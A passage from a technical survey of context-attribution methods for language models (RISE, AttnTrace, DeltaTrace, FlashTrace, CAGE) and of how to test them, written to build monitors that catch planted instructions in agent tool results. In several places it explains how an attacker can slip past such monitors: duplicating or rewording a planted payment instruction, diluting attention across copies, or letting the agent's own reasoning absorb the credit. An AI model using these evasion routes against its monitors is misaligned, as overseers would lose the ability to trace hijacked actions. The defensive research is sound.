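For example, suppose a tool reports an order as "shipped" or "delayed" equally often, and the model repeats the report with probability 0.90 and gives the other answer with probability 0.10. This time the tool returns "shipped". The answer "shipped" has a probability of 0.50 averaged over both possible reports, so the correct term is ln(0.90/0.50) = 0.59. If the report is deleted, the model might usually reply that it has no information and give "shipped" a probability of only 0.01, so the leave-one-out score would be ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50. The conditional mutual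 information, which also counts the cases where the model gives the wrong status, is 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61) = 0.37.

The single-case term is exact only if deleting the element gives the same prediction as averaging the model's predictions over the element's possible contents. The method by Shilpika and colleagues approximately meets this condition for one token at a time by averaging over substitute tokens. A whole passage has too many possible contents to list, and estimating the average adds considerable computation.

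### Where the theory of RISE fails

Sengupta and colleagues motivate their score with a story about asking for directions to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, person B repeats this, and person C says to turn right. The traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues argue that a good explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing, because B added no new information.

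The paper's score conditions A's advice on B's and B's on A's, so if the two always say the same thing, both get zero credit. The paper proves this as a corollary. To credit only A, the score would have to condition each person's advice on what came earlier, and the credit would then depend on the order of the context.

Exact copies also disprove one of the paper's main propositions, that adding redundant context leaves the scores of the original elements unchanged. For example, if a context contains a user request with a conditional mutual information of 1 and a passage with 2, their RISE scores are 0.33 and 0.67. A copy of the passage is redundant in the paper's sense, because it provides no information about the output once the original context is known. But after the copy is added, the original passage provides no information beyond the copy either, so its score falls from 0.67 to 0,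 and the request's score rises from 0.33 to 1.

The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact size of the change. When someone adds a redundant element $C'$,

$$I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}, C') = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}) - I(C'; T \mid C_{\setminus i}).$$

The original element loses as much credit as the new element could receive in its place. Irrelevant padding receives no credit, so the proposition holds for padding, but it fails for the copies and overlapping passages that RISE is meant to handle.

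Suppressing repetition creates a serious security flaw. An attacker who plants the same instruction in two tool results could push both results' scores to zero. Normalisation would then give their share to other elements, possibly including the user's request, and the manipulated action would look authorised. Sengupta and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that suppressing repetition reduces the risk from planted instructions.

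The conditional mutual information is zero for both copies only if the two elements always match. If two independent sources happen to agree this time, the true value can be positive, because it averages over cases in which they would have disagreed. The leave-one-out score would still be zero.

### What the RISE experiments found

Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They repeated, reworded or reordered parts of the prompt without changing the model's answer, and compared it with attention weights and with a method that removes elements. The results below are for 20 examples. Credit splitting measures how far a method spreads credit over repeated elements, so lower is better.

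| Method | Stability of the ranking | Overlap of the top five | Credit splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Removal | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

RISE has the least stable ranking, which Sengupta and colleagues say is expected because it moves credit away from copies. Attention splits credit less than RISE does, although the paper's text and table highlighting present RISE as the best method on this measure. The appendix reports much lower splitting for RISE, between 0.06 and 0.10, and stability between 0.69 and 0.74. No average of those figures could produce the main result, and the paper does not explain the difference.

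A second set of tests, on 30 examples, measured how much more the answer's log-probability fell after removing the two highest-ranked elements than after removing the two lowest. The difference was 3.79 ± 5.48 for both RISE and leave-one-out. Their scores for splitting credit over overlapping passages were also identical, at 0.0139 ± 0.0749. Both methods beat attention, but figures that match to the last digit suggest that the RISE code computed leave-one-out scores in these tests, so the results provide no evidence that RISE improves on leave-one-out.

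In another example from the paper, removal assigned 92% of the credit to the question and 8% to one passage. RISE-Lite, a lighter version of the paper's method, assigned almost none to the question and divided the credit among the system prompt and three passages. Sengupta and colleagues consider removal mistaken here because deleting the question disrupts the output whatever the passages contain.

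The user's question is necessary for nearly every answer, honest or manipulated, so its large share of the credit can hide from a monitor a planted sentence that changed one detail. But a score near zero for the question seems wrong by RISE's own definition. A passage can answer many questions, so it rarely reveals which one the user asked, and the question should have high conditional mutual information. RISE-Lite was probably measuring something else. A simpler solution is to score the passages only against one another, or to make the suspicious detail the target.

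### Scoring repeated elements in practice

The most direct remedy is to group near-duplicates before scoring and remove each group's members together. In the example with two copies, the group scores 2.30, and computing this takes one extra run of the model. A group's conditional mutual information is never lower than that of any of its members.

Finding the copies is the difficult part. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in a marked part of a document, search for other places that might contain it, and check each one. Hiding only the marked part left 76 to 86% of the answers from three open models correct. Also hiding the copies the model found lowered this to between 32 and 38%, which was 78% of the further drop produced by hiding every annotated copy. The method still found only about half of the pages with copies. Matching numbers and phrases without checking the matches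 reduced correct answers at least as much, but it hid three times as much of the document, since a figure such as "41%" can appear in unrelated places.

An attacker can also word the same instruction differently each time to avoid this grouping. For an agent, a monitor could therefore score all untrusted tool results as one group. If removing them together makes a payment much less likely, a slower method such as TracLLM can look for the passages responsible. The group score would also flag legitimate payments that depend on a lookup, so it is better used to trigger further checks than to block payments.

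Grouping cannot remove a copy that the model learned in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on cybersecurity texts and then gave them passages from those texts. Scores from three methods that rely on log-probabilities, including ContextCite and TracLLM, shifted downwards after training, although the passages still supported the answers. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to identify which passages the models had learned, the best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

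A monitor's designer also has to choose whether to measure which passages were indispensable or which contributed. Trinh and colleagues measured both for the passage that TracLLM ranked highest with Qwen3-32B. That passage alone provided 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing it lost only 25% of the gain, because the other passages supplied much of the same information. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removal, so it suits someone deciding whether an answer would hold up if a source were withdrawn. To detect planted instructions, a monitor should measure contribution with group scores, because an instruction planted twice is no less dangerous, even though removing one copy may have little effect.

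Neither kind of score shows which copy the model used. If a trusted file and an attacker's email contain the same account number, Yuan and colleagues' analysis implies that no combination of removals can establish which one the agent used.

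## Reading influence from attention, gradients and activations

A network processes two identical copies of a text separately, so its internal activity might show which copy the model used, which removing text cannot do. Collecting internal signals also takes far fewer runs than repeated removal, since some come from the run that produced the output and others from one or two more. These signals require access to the model's internals, so an operator who uses a closed model has to compute them on an open proxy model.

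### Attention weights

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Every layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can copy from. The attention weight on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

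where $q$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $d$ is the length of these vectors. The weights add up to one. The head then multiplies each token's value vector, which holds the information it can copy, by that token's weight and adds up the results.

The simplest attribution score for a passage is the average attention weight from the output's tokens to the passage's tokens, across all heads and layers. This average can mislead for several reasons.

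Averaging attention across heads counts every head equally, although heads do different jobs. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give the example of a model that states, based on a report on a football game, that a kicker scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated words. Even a single head's average attention can be uninformative. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found that the average attention a head gives to a relation between words does not necessarily relate to how well the model translates.

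Models also put a lot of weight on a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as full stops, which researchers call attention sinks. Finally, the weight leaves out the value vector, so a token with a weight of 0.5 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, learns a coefficient for each head. The score of a source $s$, such as a sentence, is

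$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient.

The researchers trained the coefficients by removing parts of the context. For each of 2,000 examples, they removed about half of the context's tokens at random, recorded the probability of the original output, and repeated this 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the output's log-odds. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once, and scoring a new output requires no removals.

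The evaluation used 400 examples from each of four summarisation and question-answering datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 beat average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as ContextCite, which fits a new linear model for every output using many removals. This was true even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients from a general instruction-following dataset worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself, which suggests that an operator could train AT2 once and use it for many tasks.

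Tests on poisoned contexts in *AttnTrace* make that less certain. The table shows each method's precision when it selected five passages.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Planted false passages (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 |

AT2 was better than the plain average at finding instructions but worse at finding false passages, including on the two other datasets that had them. This is probably because different heads matter for different tasks, so the learned coefficients did not transfer.

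### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* addresses a problem that learned coefficients don't solve, similar passages splitting attention among themselves. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, they receive equal weights, and because all the weights sum to one, each of the $m$ gets at most $1/m$. *AttnTrace* proves a more general limit that loosens as the keys become less alike. An attacker who plants ten versions of an instruction therefore lowers the attention on each one, much as repetition lowers Shapley values.

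The method works as follows.

1. It draws a random 40% of the passages and runs the model on them with the recorded output.
2. For each token in a passage, it averages the attention from the output over all heads and layers.
3. It scores the passage by the mean of its five highest-scoring tokens.
4. It repeats this for 30 random subsets and averages each passage's scores.

If an attacker has planted five passages, a subset contains two of them on average, so each competes with fewer others for attention. Using only five tokens per passage removes noise from the other tokens. Many of the five are attention sinks. According to the paper, these are useful because the model gathers a sentence's information at tokens such as the full stop, so attention to that token reflects the model's use of the whole sentence.

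On HotpotQA, the attacker planted five passages and each method selected five, so recall equalled precision, at 0.95 for AttnTrace and 0.80 for TracLLM. AttnTrace also handled pairs of planted texts that work only together. In the false-information version of this test, it found 99% of them and TracLLM found 91%.

The experiments also give evidence on whether a proxy model from a different family can do the attribution, which Liu and colleagues' tests left open. Llama-3.1-8B traced outputs from several closed models in contexts with three planted instructions. It found 92% of the affected passages for GPT-5's outputs, almost the same as the 93% for its own. Removing the five passages it selected reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. But this is an easy case, because each planted instruction stated the wrong answer outright, so almost any model could connect it to the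 output.

Like TracLLM, AttnTrace cannot raise alarms by itself. The researchers combined it with DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions that had flagged every clean long context in their test. Given only the three passages AttnTrace scored highest, DataSentinel flagged 6% of clean contexts and missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores input tokens by how consistently they receive strong attention across the model's layers. The method takes the strongest attention weight on each token in every layer and multiplies these values together, with a small floor so that one weak layer does not erase a token's score. The calculation runs while the model generates text. On 350 questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the method ranked the words of the correct answer slightly better than a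 more complex method called AttnLRP, scoring 0.60 against 0.57, while random ranking scored 0.11. But the evaluation used the best result from any generation step for each question, and a monitor that does not already know the answer cannot choose that step.

### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. The network can compute the gradients for all its inputs in a single backward pass, working from the output back to the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Gradient saliency scores token $i$ by the size of its gradient:

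$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1.$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values. The scores do not add up to a meaningful total, and the absolute values hide whether a token supports or opposes the output.

Saliency also ignores the effect of large changes. For example, a unit's output might equal its input up to 1 and then stay at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero because a tiny change has no effect, but cutting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. For the same reason, a model that is almost certain of its answer can have small gradients, even for the passage that made it certain. This may partly explain why gradients did so badly in the table above, although *AttnTrace* attributes their failure to noise in long contexts.

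Integrated gradients fix the problem in this example by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x_0$ to the actual input $x$:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + t(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

For the unit above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores for a smooth function satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, the difference between the output and the output at the baseline.

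The scores depend on the baseline, and most points on the path are mixtures of embeddings that represent no real token. Completeness can also fail in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. As the input moves along the path, the model may switch experts, causing a jump in the output that the gradients do not capture.

Nguyen measured how much of the output change integrated gradients left unexplained on OLMoE, which has this design. The median over 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so more steps did not reliably help. When the model kept the same experts throughout, the figure fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The size of the unexplained part correlated only weakly with performance in the deletion test (−0.26), so a large unexplained part did not mean that the ranking was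 useless.

Attribution results also depend on the output measure. When Nguyen ranked prompt tokens by their attribution to a token's logit and then to the same token's log-probability, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. A monitor's designer should therefore choose the measure before setting a threshold.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's value, such as a logit, and passes it back through the network as a quantity called relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

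$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij},$$

where $x_i$ is the value of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

This rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, so the inputs receive 60 and −58. Practical versions add a small stabilising number to the denominator. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that the total relevance then stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the stabilisers and the network's constant terms absorb.

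Conserving relevance only guarantees that the scores add up to the output's value, which may differ from the change that removing the context would cause. If a logit is 12 and would be 10 without the context, removing the context changes it by 2, but the method still has to distribute all 12. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that, under some rules, an input that cannot affect the output may receive relevance.

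Attention poses a further difficulty because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. One solution, conservative propagation, holds the attention weights fixed and passes relevance only through the values. As *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out, no relevance then reaches the queries and keys that produced the weights. The method can credit a word for the information the model copied from it, but not for causing the model to attend to another word. AttnLRP adds rules that also pass relevance through the attention weights.

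### DeltaTrace

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) divides a measured change in a response's log-probability among the source tokens, which are the tokens the user wants to score. It runs the model twice on the same recorded response, first with the original prompt and then with every source token replaced by an end-of-sequence token. The difference between the response's two log-probabilities, $\Delta F$, is the total to divide.

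The method then works backwards from the response to the embeddings. Ordinary gradients use the slope of each operation at the original input, but DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the operation's values in the two runs. For the unit whose output stops rising at 1, the input goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5 and the input gets the full credit of 1.

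When an operation multiplies two quantities that both change between the runs, the method uses the average of each over the two runs. Suppose an attention weight is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.6 in the original, and the value it multiplies is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6.

- The change in the weight gets the average value times that change, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.
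- The change in the value gets the average weight times that change, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

These add up to exactly 1.6. Slopes from the original run alone would give 3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, which is too much. Since every operation passes back exactly the total it received, the final scores add up to the measured change:

$$A_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F.$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the change in token $i$'s embedding and $m_i$ is the slope that the backward pass computes for it. A positive score means the token supports the response, and a negative score means it opposes it. An operator can add up token scores to get the score of a sentence or a whole tool result.

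Liang and colleagues give an example that shows why crediting changes in attention matters. A passage mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the question asks about the author of the play. The two names are possible answers, but the words "the author of the play" determine which name the model should use. Conservative propagation would miss the part of those words' influence that comes from redirecting attention.

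Because DeltaTrace masks all the source tokens together, it should also avoid the zero scores that leave-one-out gives to copies. In the earlier example, the scores of the two identical passages would have to add up to 2.30. The split would depend on the network's activity, so the two copies could get different scores. Liang and colleagues did not test whether those scores identify the copy the model used.

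They compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 examples, using Qwen3-8B. In most of the tasks, the model had to find numbers hidden in a long text or follow a chain of variable assignments. The rest were mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts. The table gives deletion test scores on some of the tasks for DeltaTrace and FlashTrace, which follows influence through generated text. Lower scores are better. Both papers call this measure RISE, but it is unrelated to Sengupta and colleagues' score.

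| Task | Examples | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the numbers for two keys | 100 | **0.068** | 0.072 |
| Find the numbers for four keys | 100 | **0.113** | 0.145 |
| Find the numbers for eight keys | 100 | **0.352** | 0.429 |
| Find eight numbers for one key | 100 | 0.183 | **0.116** |
| HotpotQA | 48 | 0.033 | **0.028** |
| MATH | 100 | 0.349 | **0.232** |
| MoreHopQA | 95 | 0.128 | **0.070** |

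DeltaTrace had the lowest score of the seven methods on ten of the thirteen tasks, and FlashTrace had the lowest on the three that ask for several keys. Yet on those three, DeltaTrace ranked the sentences containing the answers higher than FlashTrace did. With two keys, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens included 67% of the evidence, compared with 46% for FlashTrace. The response must therefore depend on more than the sentences that the benchmark marks as evidence.

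The deletion test probably favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because the test masks tokens in the same way as DeltaTrace's second run. On HotpotQA, the researchers also checked whether each method found every supporting fact. AttnLRP did so on 88% of questions, DeltaTrace on 85% and FlashTrace on 75%.

### When the model's own output takes the credit

Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction, writes in its reasoning that it should pay Mallory, and then proposes the payment. The reasoning is both an output of the model and an input to the payment, and the attack can be hidden whether or not the monitor scores the reasoning. If the monitor scores it, the reasoning will probably receive most of the credit, because it names the payee immediately before the tool call. If the monitor holds the reasoning fixed and scores only the prompt, the planted text may still score low, because the reasoning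 makes the payment likely even without the planted text.

Nguyen's comparison of these two choices used only integrated gradients. To exclude the model's earlier output, the baseline kept the actual embeddings of the generated tokens, so they did not change along the path and received exactly zero attribution. The resulting ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the ranking from the run in which earlier output could receive attribution.

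Nguyen describes a common mistake called the self-attribution fallacy, in which someone concludes that the prompt did not matter because earlier output received most of the credit. For example, the words just before an invented fact in a summary might receive most of the credit. An engineer might then change how the model generates text, although the real cause could be a confusing passage in the source document.

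Longer reasoning makes it harder to trace an answer back to the input. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, applied AttnLRP to correct answers from Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. AttnLRP ranked 26% of the important input tokens in the top tenth of input tokens when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when it reasoned first.

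### FlashTrace

FlashTrace, the method in the same paper, passes credit back through the reasoning in stages, or hops. In each hop, it estimates how much each token contributed to the target's internal vectors at every layer. If $z$ is the part that came from one source and $y$ is the whole vector, the contribution is

$$\max(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1).$$

This is how much the vector would shrink without that part. For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, removing $z$ reduces the size from 4 to 2, so the contribution is 2. A part that opposes the rest of the vector contributes zero.

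FlashTrace can trace a target of many tokens without repeating the calculation for each one. The information a source token can send through a head is the same for every later token, and only the attention weights differ, so FlashTrace adds up the weights first and processes each source token once.

The first hop explains the final output and divides the credit between the input and the reasoning. The second takes the reasoning as its target, giving more weight to the reasoning tokens that received more credit. Further hops repeat the process. An input token's final score adds up its credit from every hop, after scaling each later hop by the share of the credit that was still in the reasoning:

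$$c_0 + r_0 c_1 + r_0 r_1 c_2 + \dots$$

Here $c_k$ is the token's credit in hop $k$, counting from zero, and $r_k$ is the share that went to the reasoning in that hop.

With invented numbers, the payment to Mallory might work out like this.

| | User request | Tool result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Second hop | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Final score | 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17 | 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.29 | |

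After the first hop, the user's request scores higher than the tool result, so a monitor that compares the two scores would allow the payment. After the second hop, the monitor would flag the tool result.

Pan and colleagues used one additional hop in their main tests, also with Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA questions extended to long contexts, the tokens FlashTrace ranked in the top tenth included 38% of the important ones, compared with 27% for the single-hop method it builds on and 19% for AttnLRP. On tasks that involve following variable assignments, FlashTrace found 51 to 76% of the important tokens, and no other method found more than 25%. The gain on mathematics problems was small, with a deletion score of 0.348 against 0.354 for the single-hop method.

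Liang and colleagues later repeated the variable-tracking tests but ranked only the tokens in the passage and allowed larger selections for longer chains. FlashTrace found 77% of the evidence, while AttnLRP and the single-hop method each found 79%. FlashTrace's large advantage in the original tests therefore probably came from the other methods ranking tokens outside the passage, such as those in the question, above the evidence. A monitor that compares the user's request with tool results needs to rank both kinds of text, so the original tests may better reflect how it would be used.

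### CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, which builds a graph of the influence between tokens. It uses any existing attribution method to score how much every earlier token influenced each generated token. For each generated token, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the influences add up to one. In practice, Walker and Ewetz use sentences instead of tokens to save computation.

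A simple example shows the difference this makes. A model reads prompt sentences P1 and P2 and writes G1 and then G2. G1 gets 0.9 of its influence from P1 and 0.1 from P2. G2 gets 0.8 from G1, 0.2 from P2 and nothing directly from P1. A method that counts only direct influence would explain G2 entirely by P2. CAGE multiplies the influences along each path and adds up the paths:

- P1 influences G2 only through G1, for a total of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
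- P2 has a direct influence of 0.2 and an indirect one of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, for a total of 0.28.

If $A$ is the table of direct influences, one formula gives all the totals at once:

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum ends because a token can influence only later tokens.

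Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test mixed irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured the share of necessary sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE raised this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest gains came with methods that remove or replace text. The share rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with removal on Qwen3-4B, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B. CAGE also improved all 80 deletion scores in the paper's main tests, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the two other datasets. However, the irrelevant sentences all read "Unrelated sentence.", so they were much easier to dismiss than the distractions in a real document.

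*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which estimates the influence between reasoning steps using only the probabilities of later text. The number of runs it needs is proportional to the number of steps. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives tested.

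CAGE drops negative scores because they could cancel out or grow unstable as they pass along many paths. As a result, an operator's instruction that made a harmful answer less likely but didn't prevent it gets a score of zero, the same as an instruction that had no effect, so a monitor can't distinguish the two.

Making the influences add up to one causes a bigger problem for detecting unsupported statements. Every path in the graph ends in the prompt, so the prompt always gets full credit for each generated token. A sales figure that the model invented gets the same total as one it copied from a report. A monitor can still use CAGE to compare parts of the prompt, but it needs another measure to tell whether the prompt mattered at all. DeltaTrace provides one. Its scores for a report add up to a measured change in log-probability, which should be close to zero if the model would have written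 the same figure without the report.

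## Testing whether attribution scores describe the model

Different attribution methods can give different scores for the same output, so a monitor's designer needs a way to check them. The designer can test the scores for faithfulness, which is how well they predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or internals. The designer can also test them for predictive value, which is how well they separate bad outputs from good ones. Scores can have either property without the other, though people often treat success on one test as evidence of success on the other.

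If an agent's attention spreads more evenly over its context whenever it follows a planted instruction, a detector that measures this spread would catch attacks even when the tool result with the most attention is harmless. Conversely, faithful scores might trace a legitimate payment to the tool result that supplied the account number, but this doesn't help distinguish it from a fraudulent one.

### What a detector loses without faithful scores

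The clearest evidence that a measurement can predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model produces it comes from probes, which identify a direction in the model's activations that correlates with some behaviour. Researchers test whether the model uses that direction by pushing the activations along it and checking whether the behaviour changes.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) computed a direction from the average difference between a model's activations on real entities and on invented ones. The direction separated the two perfectly (AUROC 100%), but pushing the activations along it made the model refuse fewer questions and fabricate more. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe predicted how a model's reasoning would behave, but pushing along a single direction changed none of 726 cases of one type, and the probe's direction did no better than random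 ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports two equally accurate probes, but one had half the causal effect of the other.

Some predictive directions do control behaviour. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction that predicted whether answers were correct also affected the output when researchers pushed along it or erased it. The study of small models found no comparable effect for its own correctness direction. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the direction it uses controls the model's behaviour.

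Unfaithful scores can still support an alarm, but they are a poor guide to how to respond. An operator who trusts them may remove a harmless document and leave the planted one in place. An alarm alone is also a weak basis for choosing a repair. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe that detects an error somewhere in a model's earlier reasoning. Replacing the earlier text was the best repair for wrong units, but it did more harm than good when the model had taken a percentage of the wrong quantity. The researchers suggest that identifying the faulty step would allow more targeted repairs.

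Faithfulness is also a reason to expect a detector to work on new cases. If planted text causes a payment, a score that measures this influence should still work when the attacker rewords the text, while a score that relies on a side effect of past attacks may fail. A detector can work on new cases without evidence of faithfulness. The error probe kept an AUROC above 91% on types of error left out of its training, although there was no evidence that the model used the signal. But such a test covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

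### What deletion tests measure

Most of the comparisons in earlier sections rely on deletion tests. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, ran a typical version on models that read both images and text. After each removal, they scored the original response of $n$ tokens by

$$f_k = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid X^{(k)}, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the input after step $k$. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. Plotting the score against the share of the input removed gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means a better result. In the insertion test, a larger area is better.

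Which attribution method scores best can depend on which tokens the tester removes. On the MMStar benchmark, AttnLRP beat FlashTrace when the researchers removed only parts of the image, with an area of 0.384 against 0.394 (lower is better). When they removed both image and text, FlashTrace won by 0.204 to 0.219. Nguyen proposes changing only the elements that were eligible for credit and keeping everything else fixed. A test of a monitor that compares a user's request with tool results should therefore remove those elements, even if a published ranking was based on removing single words.

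A more serious fault is that deletion produces inputs unlike the model's training data. The response may become less likely because the evidence is gone, or because the model handles broken text poorly.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested attribution scores by keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleting the rest or replacing them with words from other examples. It repeated the test with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserved less of the original prediction than the highest-scoring tokens did, so 50% means the scores did no better than chance.

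In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input scores 0.50. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction. Replacing them instead lowers it to 0.61, which preserves 39%. The win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement, although the selected words are the same.

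The study covered seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The results below include those on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate logically, and IMDB, a set of long film reviews.

| Model and task | Scores | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
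| Llama-3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The deletion test would rank attention slightly above gradients for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, but the replacement test would rank it far below. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both tests and trusting results more when the tests agree. Replacement is also imperfect because the borrowed words can hint at the answer.

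Comparison with random selections also showed failures that raw scores miss. In 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, the attribution scores did worse than chance. Most of these were gradient scores, which often favoured words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. In another 120 tests on reasoning steps, a conventional measure without random selections disagreed with the win rate 53 times, and in 49 of these only the conventional measure was favourable. For one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the conventional score was 0.95 out of 1 but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost any step damaged the output, so the high score was weak evidence that the method had chosen the important steps.

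These tests are needed even when the scores look right to a person. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared the highest-scored words with words that people had marked as important. The overlap was almost uncorrelated with the win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04).

### Keeping the same amount of information

Another test randomly sets token embeddings to zero instead of cutting tokens out. It keeps each embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, so the output should change little if the scores are faithful. The reverse version sets each embedding to zero with that probability, and the output should then change a lot.

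Methods with higher average attribution scores have an unfair advantage because they keep more words. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that, on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores left more of the review in place, so they got 0.132 on the test of retained words, compared with about 0.09 for the gradient methods.

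Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average equals a common target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.6 words on average and the second keeps 1.1. The second method's scores are the squares of the first's, so the corrected test treats the two methods as equal. The tester repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

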